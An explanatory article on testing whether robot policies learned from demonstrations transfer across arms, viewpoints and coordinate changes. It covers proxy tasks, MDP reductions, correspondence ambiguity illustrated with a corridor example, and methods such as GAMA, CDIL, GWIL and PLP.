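# Testing whether learned robot policies transfer to new bodies, camera viewpoints and domains

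## What a cross-domain transfer test is

A cross-domain transfer test measures how well a robot's learned skill works after a change of setting, such as a different arm, a camera on the other side of the table, or a controller that lists its axes in another order. Robots increasingly learn skills from recorded examples instead of hand-written programs. An engineer steers an arm through a job dozens or hundreds of times, and a neural network learns to produce similar movements. A change of setting can make the learned skill useless, and making new recordings for every robot and job takes a lot of work. In the test, the learning method gets examples of some simple jobs in both settings and examples of a new job in only one. The experimenter then measures whether the robot can do the new job in the other setting.

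Suppose a kitchen has two robot arms, an old one and a new one with more joints and a different gripper. People have guided both arms through moving a cup between marked spots on the counter. They have guided only the old arm through putting the cup on a shelf. Can the new arm put the cup on the shelf?

### Policies, domains and tasks

A policy is the learned function that maps what a robot observes to the action it takes. For a kitchen robot, the observation might be the joint angles and a camera image, and the action might be a small movement of the gripper plus a command to open or close it. The policy runs in a loop, several times a second or faster.

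The usual mathematical model of this loop is a Markov decision process (MDP), written (S, A, T, R). S is the set of possible states of the robot and its surroundings, and A is the set of available actions. The transition function T gives the state that follows when the robot takes a given action in a given state. The reward function R assigns a number to each state and action, for instance 1 when the cup is on the shelf and 0 otherwise. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. Real robots rarely observe everything relevant, so in practice "state" often means whatever the policy receives. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025), a survey, uses the word for joint readings, images, instructions and past observations.

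*Domain Adaptive Imitation Learning* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2019) defines a domain as everything in a robot's decision problem except the reward function, including the distribution of starting states. A domain therefore specifies the robot's body and the physics, but not what the robot should do. A task is a label, such as "walking" or "putting the cup on the shelf", for the behaviour that a reward function picks out. The same task can require different reward functions in different domains. For example, two humanoids of different build need different reward functions to produce walking. A person must therefore judge whether two robots are doing the same task before a test can begin.

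Behavioural cloning (BC) is the simplest way to turn demonstrations into a policy. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes it as ordinary supervised learning, in which the network receives a recorded state s and outputs an action π(s), and training adjusts the network's weights to bring π(s) closer to the recorded action a. Training commonly minimises the average of ‖π(s) − a‖² over all recorded pairs and uses no reward. The known weakness of BC is covariate shift, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists among the main obstacles to relying on cloned policies. Small errors carry the robot into states that the demonstrator never visited, where the policy has no examples to copy, and the errors grow. Swapping the arm makes this worse, because the new arm starts out in states that the shelf demonstrations never contained.

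### The two-by-two grid

All the data in the kitchen can be sorted by arm and by job. The old arm, which has demonstrations of the shelf job, is the source domain, and the new arm, which has no demonstrations of that job, is the target domain. Moving the cup along the counter is the proxy task, a simple task that people demonstrate in both domains so that a method can learn how the domains correspond. Putting the cup on the shelf is the target task.

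| | Source domain (old arm) | Target domain (new arm) |
|---|---|---|
| **Proxy task** (cup along the counter) | demonstrations | demonstrations |
| **Target task** (cup onto the shelf) | demonstrations | none: this is the test |

Training has two phases. In the alignment phase, the method uses the counter demonstrations of both arms to learn a correspondence between them or a shared representation. In the adaptation phase, it trains on the old arm's shelf demonstrations. The experimenter then runs the resulting policy on the new arm and counts how often the cup ends up on the shelf, using the reward function for this pairing of arm and task only to score the policy. Researchers call a success under these conditions zero-shot transfer, because the method has had no demonstrations of the target task in the target domain and no practice at it there. Watahiki, Iwase and colleagues (2024) follow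 this scheme closely in *Cross-Domain Policy Transfer by Representation Alignment via Multi-Domain Behavioral Cloning*. They ran 100 trials per trained policy and repeated the training with nine random seeds.

Success on the new arm is informative because neither set of demonstrations is enough alone. The new arm appears only in the counter demonstrations, which contain nothing about the shelf. The exception is when the two arms are so alike that the old arm's policy would have worked unchanged, which can be checked by running that policy on the new arm. *UniLatent* (2026), a method for moving camera-based policies between robot arms, includes such a check in simulation. Policies trained on one arm succeeded in 80 to 97% of runs on that arm and in 0 to 5% on the other two, even though all three arms had seven joints and a two-jaw gripper and took the same kind of gripper-position commands.

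Failure is harder to interpret. The method may have learned a poor correspondence, or it may have cloned the shelf task badly even for the old arm, so the results should include the success rate on the old arm. Another possibility is that the new arm cannot do the job at all. Kim and colleagues observe that a robot cannot imitate a human task that requires joints only the human has.

### Settings that look similar

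Few-shot adaptation allows a little training data for the target task in the target domain. In its experiments on real arms, *UniLatent* used ten demonstrations of each task on the new robot and reached 27 successes in 30 runs. The same ten demonstrations without transfer from the source robot gave 11 in 30, so part of the score did not depend on transfer. In other cases, none of it might. Chu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Supervised Cross-Domain Imitation Learning*, typically gave their method one expert run of the target task in the target domain, plus 101 further runs, of which 100 were random. On a simulated robot called Ant, a variant that ignored the source domain got an average reward of about 3,920, against 3,670 for the full method. On another, HalfCheetah, the same variant got about −2 and the full method 4,170. The full method's scores on the two robots are similar, and only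 the comparison with target data alone shows that the source domain helped on HalfCheetah but not on Ant.

Other methods provide no demonstrations in the cell but let the robot practise in it. In *Learning Invariant Feature Spaces to Transfer Skills with Reinforcement Learning*, Gupta, Devin and colleagues (2017) had a simulated four-link arm learn to press a button by trial and error, with a bonus for behaving like a three-link arm that could already press it. The four-link arm came close to perfect success within 7 rounds of training, but without the bonus it never succeeded in 75 rounds. In *Domain Adaptive Imitation Learning with Visual Observation*, Choi, Chae and colleagues (2023) also avoid proxy tasks. They train the robot in the target domain on a reward computed from images of the source expert. They object that proxy tasks need expert demonstrations in the target domain, which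 may not be available, and this is a fair objection for many real deployments. But a robot that practises can repair a faulty correspondence, so its final score shows how much the source data helped it learn and is weak evidence of how good the correspondence was at the start.

The hardest case is a robot with no data, where the whole right-hand column is empty and something other than demonstrations has to supply the correspondence. In simulation, *UniLatent* gets it from geometry. Software uses 3D models of both robots to render about 110,000 image pairs, each showing the two robots with their grippers in the same pose, and a network learns to give both images in a pair the same internal code. Average success on the new arms was 76%. This requires an accurate model of each robot and a shared set of commands. Domae, Shirai and colleagues (2026), in *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation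 Models*, a survey of what remains to be done when a learned model is used on a new robot, point out that the same commanded displacement need not produce the same physical behaviour, since a different gripper touches the object differently. A good score on a proxy-task test is weak evidence of how a policy will perform on a robot with no data, because the proxy demonstrations have already taught the policy how to move the new arm.

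### What "out of distribution" refers to

Out of distribution (OOD) means outside what a particular training set covers, so calling something OOD is meaningful only if you name the set. The three sets in the kitchen example are the old arm's counter demonstrations, the new arm's counter demonstrations, and the old arm's shelf demonstrations.

Moving the cup along the counter is in distribution for either arm relative to that arm's own counter demonstrations, apart from accidents such as an unusual starting pose. Putting the cup on the shelf with the old arm is out of distribution relative to the counter demonstrations but in distribution relative to the shelf demonstrations. Both comparisons can matter for the same policy. After the alignment phase, Watahiki and colleagues freeze the parts of the network that take in states and output actions, and update only the part in between. The frozen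 parts have therefore not trained on the shelf task, although the policy as a whole has.

Putting the cup on the shelf with the new arm is OOD relative to each of the three sets separately. The pooled sets include both the arm and the task but not the combination, so the novelty is milder than the term "OOD" alone suggests. The novelty is greater if the shelf is higher than the new arm ever reached in its counter demonstrations, because the policy then needs states, and perhaps movements, that it has never seen from that arm.

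Published uses of the "OOD" label need the same care. In one maze experiment by Watahiki and colleagues, the "OOD" task is to take a detour. The alignment data contain only shortest paths, but the source demonstrations include the detour, so the task is OOD relative to the alignment data but not to the policy's full training data. Kim and colleagues place their 12 test goals as far as possible from the proxy goals. One cannot tell from distance alone whether a goal lies inside a gap in the trained range (interpolation) or past its end (extrapolation), and a policy may succeed at one and fail at the other.

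The phases can also overlap. In *Cross-domain Imitation from Observations*, Raychaudhuri, Paul and colleagues (2021) used source demonstrations of the target task to help learn the correspondence. When they left them out of this step, the score for transfer from a six-legged to a four-legged robot fell from 0.78 to 0.46 of expert performance. So when they test the full method, they are not applying the correspondence to an entirely new task.

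### Four kinds of change

A change of coordinates alters only the numbers that describe the robot and its world, for example by swapping the x and y axes, so the experimenter knows the exact correspondence between the two domains. A change of body alters the joints, legs or gripper, and an exact correspondence may not exist. A change of viewpoint moves the camera, so the same scene produces a different image, but the arm and its controls stay the same. A change of required actions means the target task needs movements absent from the proxy data, such as opening a window when every proxy demonstration closes one.

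Coordinates, body and viewpoint are part of the domain, while the required actions are part of the task, so one experiment can vary both domain and task. In the window example, Watahiki and colleagues change the task and also move the camera. Dynamics, meaning how the world responds to an action, usually change with the body, but experimenters also vary them alone by adding noise or doubling the friction. The definition of "domain" varies between papers. Domae and colleagues use "domain shift" only for changes such as new lighting on the same robot, and treat a new body separately. Under their definition, a gripper with a different number of fingers is an embodiment problem even if the goal is still to lift the cup, because the grasp has to change.

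### Where the design comes from

Gupta and colleagues set out the four cells in 2017, using a proxy skill that both robots have learned and a test skill that only the source robot has. Their motivating case was passing a cooking skill from one home robot to another. They mostly matched the states of the two arms by time step, which assumes that both arms perform the proxy skill at about the same rate. The target robot then learned the test skill through reinforcement learning, that is, trial and error guided by reward. GAMA, a method from Kim and colleagues, does not need matched timing. It learns from unpaired demonstrations that start from different positions and differ up to twofold in length. It also translates actions as well as states, so the policy can run in the target domain without further practice. Kim and colleagues also proposed two measures that other transfer tests can use.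 Alignment complexity is the number of proxy tasks a method needs before zero-shot transfer works, and adaptation complexity is the number of source demonstrations of the target task it needs.

Raychaudhuri and colleagues then learned from recordings of the source robot's states without its actions, which is closer to what a video provides. Their robot still has to move at random in the target domain to discover how its actions change its own body, so it gets experience in that domain, though not practice at the target task. Watahiki and colleagues train one policy with an internal representation that both domains share, instead of translating one domain into the other, because a robot without legs has no exact counterpart for the way a legged one walks. The papers also use different terms. The source domain is the "expert" domain in both the 2019 and the 2021 work, while the target domain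 is "self" in the first and "agent" in the second. The letter x stands for the target domain in Kim and colleagues but the source domain in Watahiki and colleagues, so it is easy to confuse the two domains when reading their equations.

In 2026, Chu and colleagues sorted the variants by the supervision they need. In the supervised setting, experts demonstrate proxy tasks in both domains, as in the grid above. In the unsupervised setting, experts give demonstrations only in the source domain, and the method usually has to interact with the target domain. The semi-supervised setting, which they introduce, has no proxy tasks but adds a few expert demonstrations of the target task in the target domain, together with a larger set of imperfect runs. This removes the grid's top row and puts a little data in the cell that a zero-shot test leaves empty.

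These categories are useful, but the boundaries between them are unclear. Chu and colleagues list the method of Kim and colleagues as unsupervised in their introduction and as a proxy-task method a few pages later. The second label is correct, because the method needs demonstrations from both domains. Chu and colleagues also say that proxy tasks give more accurate alignment and more stable transfer but require much more data collection. Their experiments do not test this, since none of the three rival methods they ran uses proxy tasks.

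## Choosing proxy tasks that determine the correspondence between domains

The designer of a transfer test first has to choose the proxy tasks. In a zero-shot test, demonstrations of these tasks are the method's main evidence about which states and actions in one domain match which in the other. Sometimes several correspondences fit the demonstrations equally well. More training does not help then, because a wrong correspondence can fit the proxy data perfectly.

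### A corridor with two correspondences

For example, a robot in a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5, can move one cell left, move one cell right, or stay. The source and target domains are both copies of this corridor, but the learning method gets no information about which cell in one copy matches which cell in the other. The only proxy task is "reach either end". Demonstrations start from every cell, and the robot takes the shortest route to the nearest end and stays there. From cell 3, it goes left half the time and right half the time.

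Two correspondences fit these demonstrations. The identity matches each cell with the cell of the same number, and left with left. The reflection matches cell s with cell 6 − s, and left with right. The reflection fits because mirroring the target demonstrations gives exactly the source demonstrations.

Now let the target task be "reach cell 1". In the source domain, the cloned policy moves left from every cell. Under the identity, the target robot also moves left and succeeds. Under the reflection, which made no errors on the proxy task, a target robot in cell 3 corresponds to a source robot in cell 3. The source policy outputs "left", which the reflection translates back to "right", so the robot enters cell 4. Cell 4 corresponds to source cell 2, where the policy again outputs "left", so the robot moves right to cell 5, as far as possible from the goal.

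Adding a second proxy task, "reach cell 4", rules out the reflection. In the target demonstrations of this task, the robot stops in cell 4. The reflection would match these with source demonstrations in which the robot stops in cell 2, but there are none for this task, so the identity is the only correspondence left.

### MDP reductions

Kim and colleagues define exactly what a correspondence has to preserve. For a given task, let O(s, a) = 1 if at least one optimal policy reaches state s and takes action a there, and 0 otherwise. Here x marks the target domain and y the source domain. An MDP reduction from x to y is a pair of functions (φ, ψ), where φ turns target states into source states and ψ turns target actions into source actions. It has to meet three conditions:

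1. If O_y(φ(s), ψ(a)) = 1, then O_x(s, a) = 1. Any target choice that translates into an optimal source choice is itself optimal.
2. If O_y(s′, a′) = 1, then at least one target state translates into s′ and at least one target action translates into a′. Nothing the source expert does lacks a counterpart.
3. If O_y(φ(s), ψ(a)) = 1, then T_y(φ(s), ψ(a)) = φ(T_x(s, a)), where T gives the next state. Acting and then translating leads to the same place as translating and then acting.

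The functions φ and ψ need not be one-to-one. Suppose the new kitchen arm can hold its gripper in a given place with its elbow up or down, while the old arm has only one posture for that place. Then φ can map both postures to the same source state. If φ and ψ are one-to-one and onto, Kim and colleagues call the reduction an MDP permutation. They give the example of one robot seen from two viewpoints. Two MDPs are alignable if a reduction exists in either direction.

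Both corridor maps are reductions for the task "reach either end". For instance, suppose the target robot moves left from cell 2 to cell 1. The reflected move is right from cell 4 to cell 5, which is the mirror image of cell 1.

Reductions matter because they let us turn an optimal source policy into an optimal target policy, as Kim and colleagues' Theorem 1 shows. Let π_y be an optimal source policy, and let g map source actions back to target actions, so that ψ(g(a′)) = a′ for every source action a′ that is optimal in some state. Then the policy g(π_y(φ(s))) is optimal in the target domain. In any target state s, the source policy picks an optimal action for φ(s), and g turns it into a target action a. The pair (s, a) therefore translates into an optimal source pair, so (s, a) is optimal by condition 1. Since this holds in every target state, the target policy is optimal.

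The theorem assumes discrete states and actions, deterministic dynamics and a "unichain" property, under which every policy can get from any state to any other. The unichain property is strong as written because it covers every possible policy, and a corridor robot that always stays put violates it. Kim and colleagues call the assumptions weak because physics is largely deterministic and unichains describe many behaviours, such as walking. The proof needs the property to ensure that the source expert visits every state, so that its choice in φ(s) is meaningful for every s. In the corridor, starting demonstrations from every cell also ensures this. The expert on a real arm visits only a small part of the state space, and the theorem does not cover cases where φ leads outside that part.

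Theorem 1 also applies in only one direction, because it requires the target domain to reduce to the source domain. It covers a new robot with spare postures that the old one lacks, but not the reverse. In some of Kim and colleagues' experiments, a two-link arm learns from a three-link arm, and an exact reduction may not exist. They call such pairs "weakly alignable", meaning that the conditions don't hold exactly but the domains intuitively share structure. For these pairs, the experiments are the only evidence that transfer works.

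Kim and colleagues' Theorem 2 shows how to recognise a reduction from behaviour. A state map f and an action map g turn the source policy π_y into a policy for the target domain, g(π_y(f(s))). The two conditions are that this policy is optimal in the target domain, and that its transitions, translated into source states and actions, have the same distribution as the source expert's. If the target MDP reduces to the source MDP, some f and g meet both conditions. Conversely, any f and g that meet both come from a reduction, provided that g maps different source actions to different target actions and the source policy takes every optimal action with nonzero probability. GAMA's training objective approximates the two conditions.

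Theorem 2 guarantees a reduction for the tasks in the data, which may not be the reduction the experimenter intended. With the single proxy task, the reflected corridor map achieves both aims exactly but still drives the robot to cell 5.

### Which proxy tasks break the tie

For a task demonstrated in two domains, let Γ be the set of all reductions between the two MDPs. Two tasks are jointly alignable if their sets Γ share at least one reduction. With several proxy tasks, the candidates are the reductions that belong to every task's set. Kim and colleagues argue that this intersection tends to shrink as tasks are added, so a reduction drawn from it is more likely to work on a new task. They compare this with supervised learning, where more training data rules out models that do well only on the training set.

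Joint alignability ensures that a correct correspondence is among the candidates, but the method may still pick another one. "Reach either end" and "reach cell 1" are jointly alignable because the identity works for both, but the reflection is also a candidate because it fits "reach either end". A safe design must meet a stricter condition: every correspondence that fits all the proxy tasks must also fit the target task. This condition still allows more than one candidate. If the target task were "reach cell 3", the identity and the reflection would both succeed, so the method could pick either.

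| Proxy tasks in the corridor | Correspondences that fit | Outcome on "reach cell 1" |
|---|---|---|
| Reach either end | identity, reflection | depends on the choice |
| Reach either end; reach cell 3 | identity, reflection | depends on the choice |
| Reach either end; reach cell 4 | identity | success |
| Reach cell 2; reach cell 4 (mixed, no task labels) | identity, reflection | depends on the choice |
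| Reach cell 2; reach cell 4 (with task labels) | identity | success |
| Reach cell 4 in the source, reach cell 2 in the target, under one label | reflection | drives to cell 5 |

A proxy task helps determine the correspondence only if it looks different under the wrong correspondence. A thousand more demonstrations of "reach either end" would not help, because that task is symmetric, and neither would adding "reach cell 3", which is symmetric too.

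When pooled without labels, the demonstrations of "reach cell 2" and "reach cell 4" form a set that is its own mirror image. Giving each demonstration a task label that both domains share rules out the reflection, because the method must then match the cell 2 runs in one domain with the cell 2 runs in the other. This works only if the labels are correct. If someone labels tasks by what is on the left while standing on opposite sides of the two corridors, the method will learn the reflection.

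A mislabelled task also shows why proxy tasks must be checked together. Kim and colleagues treat joint alignability as an equivalence relation, but it is not transitive. The identity correspondence fits both "reach either end" and the correctly labelled "reach cell 4", and the reflection fits both "reach either end" and the mislabelled version, but no correspondence fits both versions of "reach cell 4". A designer needs one correspondence that fits the whole collection, including the target task.

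*Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* (2026) describes the same problem outside robotics, in methods that learn to translate between two sets of images by matching their overall distributions. The obstacle is a measure-preserving automorphism, which is a way of rearranging the data that leaves its distribution unchanged. The corridor's reflection is one. In the paper's example of translating handwritten digits into rotated ones, existing methods turn a digit into a rotated version of a different digit. The remedy in the title is a single known match. One matched pair of cells is also enough in the corridor, unless it is the middle cell, which the reflection leaves in place.

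*Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability* (2025) builds on a 2024 result by Shrestha and Fu, who learn a single translation that must match the two domains separately under each label. They proved that two labels can be enough to determine the translation if the data under them are sufficiently diverse. This agrees with the corridor example, where one labelled pair of tasks determines the correspondence but any number of symmetric pairs does not.

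Some methods add their own constraint to choose among correspondences that match equally well. Raychaudhuri and colleagues note that matching distributions alone can pair states in random order. A common fix is cycle consistency, which requires that translating a state to the other domain and back returns the original state. The reflection passes this check, since reflecting twice changes nothing. Raychaudhuri and colleagues point out that a mapping can also pass by sending the start of a task to its end and back again, so they also require matched states to be equally close to the end of the task. Without this requirement, transfer from a four-legged robot to the two-legged HalfCheetah fell from 1.00 to 0.43 of expert performance, though a letter-tracing task lost only 0.09. Knowing how much of the task remains rules out time reversal, but it would not help in the corridor, where cells 2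 and 4 are both one step from an end.

### Imitation without proxy tasks

Fickinger, Cohen and colleagues (2021) use no proxy tasks in *Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport*. They argue that requiring such tasks rules out imitating a never-before-seen expert and transferring to a new robot. Their method, Gromov-Wasserstein Imitation Learning (GWIL), needs one demonstration of the target task from the source domain. The robot then practises in the target domain and is rewarded for making the overall shape of its behaviour resemble the expert's.

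"Shape" here means the distances between points. Let z₁, z₂, … be the state-action pairs in the expert's run and w₁, w₂, … those in the robot's run. A coupling u is a table of weights in which u_ij is the share of z_i that the method matches with w_j. The squared Gromov-Wasserstein distance is

GW² = min over u of Σ |d_E(z_i, z_k) − d_A(w_j, w_l)|² u_ij u_kl,

where the sum runs over all i, j, k and l, and d_E and d_A measure distance within the expert's and the robot's domain. Each term takes two expert points and the two robot points matched with them, and penalises any difference between the two distances. The formula never compares an expert state directly with a robot state, so the domains can have different numbers of dimensions. In one experiment, a cart balancing a pole, with five state-action dimensions, learned from a pendulum with three.

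This is also why GWIL cannot distinguish a behaviour from its mirror image. In the corridor, the distance between cells i and j is |i − j|, and reflecting both cells leaves it unchanged. When the expert drives from cell 3 to cell 1, a robot that drives from cell 3 to cell 5 gets a perfect score. The Gromov-Wasserstein distance between the two behaviours also ignores the order of the time steps.

Fickinger and colleagues prove that if two domains match exactly under some isometry, a map that preserves distances, with the same rewards, transitions and starting states, then GWIL's best policy is isometric to an optimal one. They acknowledge that this policy need not be optimal itself. In their first experiment, the robot learns in a reflected copy of the expert's maze, where every policy isometric to an optimal one is also optimal. In their last experiment, a two-legged walker learns from a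 running cheetah and runs forward or backward depending on the random seed.

They add that running several seeds makes it possible to find an optimal policy. But someone then has to pick the seed whose policy runs forward, which requires knowledge of the target task in the target domain. A zero-shot test withholds that knowledge, so the score should be an average over all seeds.

Chu and colleagues report that GWIL barely learned anything in their comparison. On a one-legged robot called Hopper, it scored 9.8, against about 2,290 for their method. They suspect that the isometry problem caused this. Their evidence is weak, because they replaced GWIL's practice in the target domain with a fixed dataset, which removed a central part of the method. If mirror-image solutions were the cause, some seeds should also have done much better than others, as with the walker, but the five Hopper scores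 had a standard deviation of only 0.03.

Methods without proxy tasks still need assumptions about what the domains share. In GWIL, the distance functions encode these assumptions. Fickinger and colleagues use ordinary Euclidean distance in both domains, so measuring one coordinate in millimetres instead of metres could change which behaviours count as similar. Proxy tasks take more work, but an experimenter can inspect them to see what they rule out.

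### What the demonstrations must contain

A set of proxy tasks that is sound in theory can still fail because of how people demonstrate the tasks. Watahiki and colleagues give three requirements for their method, and the first two also apply to most other methods.

The two domains should solve each proxy task in a similar way. Suppose that, in the corridor, the source demonstrator always goes left from cell 3 and the target demonstrator always goes right. Both behave optimally, but only the source data contain a move from cell 3 to cell 2, and only the target data contain a move from cell 3 to cell 4. The reflection fits these demonstrations exactly and the identity does not, so a good method will choose the wrong map. The source robot will still do the target task perfectly, and judging by the scores alone, the method will seem to be at fault. Watahiki and colleagues avoided this in their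 mazes by making both robots take shortest routes. They trained the four-legged Ant to walk in each of four directions and then steered it along routes from a search algorithm.

The proxy tasks should also cover a broad enough range of states. Watahiki and colleagues freeze the state encoder after alignment, so it is never trained on states that appear only in the target task. If the kitchen arms never lift the cup off the counter in the proxy demonstrations, a failure at shelf height may only mean that the new arm's encoder had no data from that height, which makes it poor evidence that the method learned a wrong correspondence at counter height. In their block-lifting test, blocks can start at any of 27 points in a 3 × 3 × 3 grid. The proxy tasks leave out every point that shares the target's height or its horizontal position, which leaves 16. The target position is therefore new, but the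 arm has worked around or beside it.

Watahiki and colleagues say that neither their method nor earlier ones can handle new objects. Kim and colleagues' robots learn from reaching tasks and then push a block, but the correspondence doesn't have to translate a new object. The state in the pushing task is the same as in reaching, with no entry for the block, and the block always starts in the same place, so the robot can push it without observing it. A good score on this test is evidence that the method can transfer a new movement, but not that it could cope with a block whose position varies.

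The last requirement applies only to methods that align demonstrations by time. Watahiki and colleagues optionally use temporal cycle-consistency (TCC), which takes a frame from one demonstration, finds the closest frame in a demonstration from the other domain, and then finds the closest frame to that one in the first demonstration. Training pushes the encoder to make this search return to the starting frame. This fails if the robot visits the same state twice, for example when it slides a cup to the right and then back. The encoder gives both visits the same code, so the search can return to the wrong one, and training then pushes the encoder to separate identical states.

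TCC helped in some of the paper's tests and hurt in others. It raised success from 0.54 to 0.70 when Ant learned from a simple point robot in the larger maze, but lowered it from 0.64 to 0.33 in the window-opening test. The paper does not establish whether repeated states caused the drop. A designer comparing methods with and without temporal alignment should choose proxy tasks without repeated states, or the comparison will be unfair to the methods that use alignment.

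### How many tasks and demonstrations

In the larger maze, Watahiki and colleagues normally used about 1,000 demonstrations of 100 proxy tasks, which combined 25 goals with four starting areas. Success rose with more demonstrations and with more tasks, but levelled off short of perfect transfer. They attribute this plateau, which was clearest for transfer to Ant, to imperfect alignment. Each result is an average of three training runs with one fixed goal, so small differences mean little. Raychaudhuri and colleagues also found that more proxy tasks generally improved transfer, although with fewer tasks their method still outperformed the methods it was compared with in most cases.

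Raychaudhuri and colleagues, like Kim and colleagues, attribute the trend to each task ruling out some state maps. That is plausible, but adding tasks usually also adds demonstrations and widens the region they cover, and neither experiment separates these effects. A further experiment could do so by fixing the number of demonstrations and the region they cover, then comparing the effect of adding symmetric tasks with that of adding asymmetric ones. If the trend comes from ruling out wrong maps, only the asymmetric tasks should help.

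Comparisons across environments are no clearer. With swapped axes, Watahiki and colleagues' basic method succeeded 48% of the time in a small maze with 18 proxy tasks and 93% of the time in a larger maze with 100. But their reimplementation of Raychaudhuri and colleagues' method succeeded 100% of the time in the small maze, so 18 tasks were enough for at least one method.

Kim and colleagues leave open how to design a minimal set of proxy tasks in a principled way. One can list and check every correspondence for a small corridor, but not for a real robot. A designer can still list the likely confusions, such as a mirror image, two swapped axes or a reversed direction of time. If any of these would leave the labelled proxy data looking the same but ruin the target task, the test needs another proxy task. One well-chosen task may rule out more confusions than dozens placed at random.

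### Whether the choice of tasks gives away the answer

Choosing proxy tasks this way can look like building the answer into the test, because the designer picks tasks that both robots solve in the same way, labels them so that the method can pair them up, and makes sure that they exclude the wrong correspondences. In the window-opening experiment, for example, Watahiki and colleagues split the proxy task of closing a window into four tasks according to the window's position, to make alignment easier. The labels then contain information about where the window is, which the method would otherwise have had to work out from two different camera views.

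Transfer between domains is meaningful only if they share structure. If no reduction exists between two domains, there is no correct correspondence, and a low score is not evidence against the method. The experimenter has already assumed some shared structure by deciding what counts as the same task for both robots. Proxy tasks that reveal this structure are like a training set that is relevant to the test set.

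## How transfer methods use the proxy data

Published methods use different information to turn proxy demonstrations into a policy for the new arm. Some need the source robot's actions, and one lets the target robot move randomly. The methods also use the source demonstrations of the target task at different stages. To compare two methods' success rates fairly, readers need to know what data each had.

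### GAMA: translating states and actions

GAMA (Generative Adversarial MDP Alignment), the method of Kim and colleagues, learns a state map f from new-arm states to old-arm states and an action map g from old-arm actions to new-arm actions. The alignment phase works as follows:

1. Behavioural cloning on the old arm's proxy demonstrations produces a source policy π for each proxy task.
2. A dynamics model P learns from the new arm's proxy demonstrations to predict that arm's next state from its present state and action.
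3. For each recorded state s of the new arm, the current maps propose the action g(π(f(s))). The imitation loss is the squared difference between this action and the recorded one.
4. P predicts where the proposed action leads, and f translates the predicted state. The result is a translated transition, made up of a source state, a source action and the source state that should follow.
5. A discriminator, which is a classifier with a separate copy for each proxy task, learns to distinguish translated transitions from real ones in the old arm's data. Training then adjusts f and g to make the two harder to distinguish while also lowering the imitation loss.

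The corridor shows why the imitation loss is not enough. When the task is "reach cell 1", the source policy moves left from cells 2, 3, 4 and 5, so a state map that sends all four cells to cell 3 would still produce the right action every time. But the translated transitions would then include moves left from cell 3 that end in cell 3. Such transitions never occur in the source data, so the discriminator can detect the error.

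Step 4 uses a model instead of the real arm because training requires computing how a small change in g would change the next state. But the model learns only from expert demonstrations, so its predictions are unreliable for actions that no demonstrator took, and g may output many such actions early in training.

For the shelf task, GAMA clones a new source policy from the old arm's shelf demonstrations and runs it between the fixed maps f and g. A variant also learns the inverse of f, translates the shelf demonstrations, and clones a policy for the new arm from the result. For camera images, Kim and colleagues use a network trained on the proxy data to compress each image into a short code, then align the codes.

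During training, GAMA queries a source policy at translated states. That policy is a network cloned from the demonstrations, so GAMA does not need an expert to answer queries, although Raychaudhuri and colleagues list this as a requirement.

### CDIL: translating demonstrations without actions

Later papers call Raychaudhuri and colleagues' method CDIL, for cross-domain imitation learning, although Chu and colleagues use the same abbreviation for the whole field. The method's main function, F, maps source states to target states, the opposite direction to GAMA's f, and a second function, B, maps target states back to source states. The method needs no source actions, so its discriminators compare pairs of consecutive states.

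Cycle consistency adds the penalty ‖B(F(s)) − s‖², which is small when F maps a state s to the other domain and B maps it back to nearly the same state. Both maps also pass through a shared internal code. Another classifier learns to identify the domain from two consecutive codes, and training adjusts the encoders to make this harder. This is meant to remove details of the body from the codes while keeping details of the task. Without this classifier, transfer from a six-legged to a four-legged robot fell from 0.78 to 0.28 of expert performance, but performance on letter tracing fell by only 0.01.

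CDIL also estimates how far each state is through its demonstration. A state at step t of a demonstration that ends at step H gets the value γ^(H − t), where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the final state gets 1 and a state ten steps earlier gets about 0.35. One network per domain and proxy task learns to predict this value, and training penalizes the maps when a state and its translation have different predicted values.

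After alignment, F turns the old arm's shelf demonstrations into sequences of new-arm states, which still lack actions. To supply them, the new arm moves at random, and an inverse dynamics model learns from these movements which action leads from one state to the next. The model then fills in the missing actions, and behavioural cloning on the completed demonstrations produces the final policy. Filling in actions this way has two likely weak points. The random movements may rarely resemble lifting a cup. And if F produces two consecutive states that the new arm cannot move between in one step, no correct action exists, but the model still outputs one.

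CDIL uses the source demonstrations of the target task during alignment, as does the version Watahiki and colleagues reimplemented for comparison. Their own method does not use these demonstrations until the adaptation phase.

### PLP: one policy with a shared middle

Watahiki and colleagues' method, Portable Latent Policy (PLP), trains a single network with three parts. A state encoder e turns either robot's state into a code z, a common policy c turns the code into a latent action, and an action decoder u turns the latent action into a command for that robot. The encoder and decoder also receive a domain label d, and the common policy also receives a task label k.

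The behavioural-cloning loss is

L_BC = average of ‖u_d(c(e_d(s), k), s) − a‖²,

where s is a recorded state, a is the action recorded there, and the average runs over the proxy demonstrations of both domains. This is the squared-error loss of ordinary BC, applied to both robots at once. It can still leave the robots with separate sets of codes, because nothing in the formula requires the old arm's code for "cup at the left mark" to resemble the new arm's.

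The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) loss pushes the two sets of codes together:

L_MMD = E[κ(z_src, z′_src)] + E[κ(z_tgt, z′_tgt)] − 2E[κ(z_src, z_tgt)].

Here z_src and z′_src are the codes of two randomly chosen source states, z_tgt and z′_tgt are the codes of two randomly chosen target states, and E is the average over these choices. The kernel κ(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/h) measures similarity, and is 1 when two codes coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The rate of this fall depends on h, which Watahiki and colleagues fix at 1. The loss is high when codes resemble others from their own domain more than codes from the other domain, and zero when the two distributions are identical.

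Shrinking every code towards a single point would also bring the loss to 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, without aligning anything. Watahiki and colleagues found that the codes did shrink and that performance suffered, so they divide each distance by the average distance in the batch before applying the kernel.

Temporal cycle-consistency (TCC), the optional loss for matching frames, takes two demonstrations of the same proxy task, one from each domain, with codes u_1, u_2, … and v_1, v_2, …. For each u_i it computes a weighted average of the other demonstration's codes:

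ṽ_i = Σ_j w_ij v_j, where w_ij is proportional to exp(−‖u_i − v_j‖).

Nearby codes get most of the weight, so ṽ_i is a soft version of the nearest neighbour. The probability p_ik that ṽ_i leads back to frame k of the first demonstration is proportional to exp(−‖ṽ_i − u_k‖²). The loss is L_TCC = −Σ_i log p_ii.

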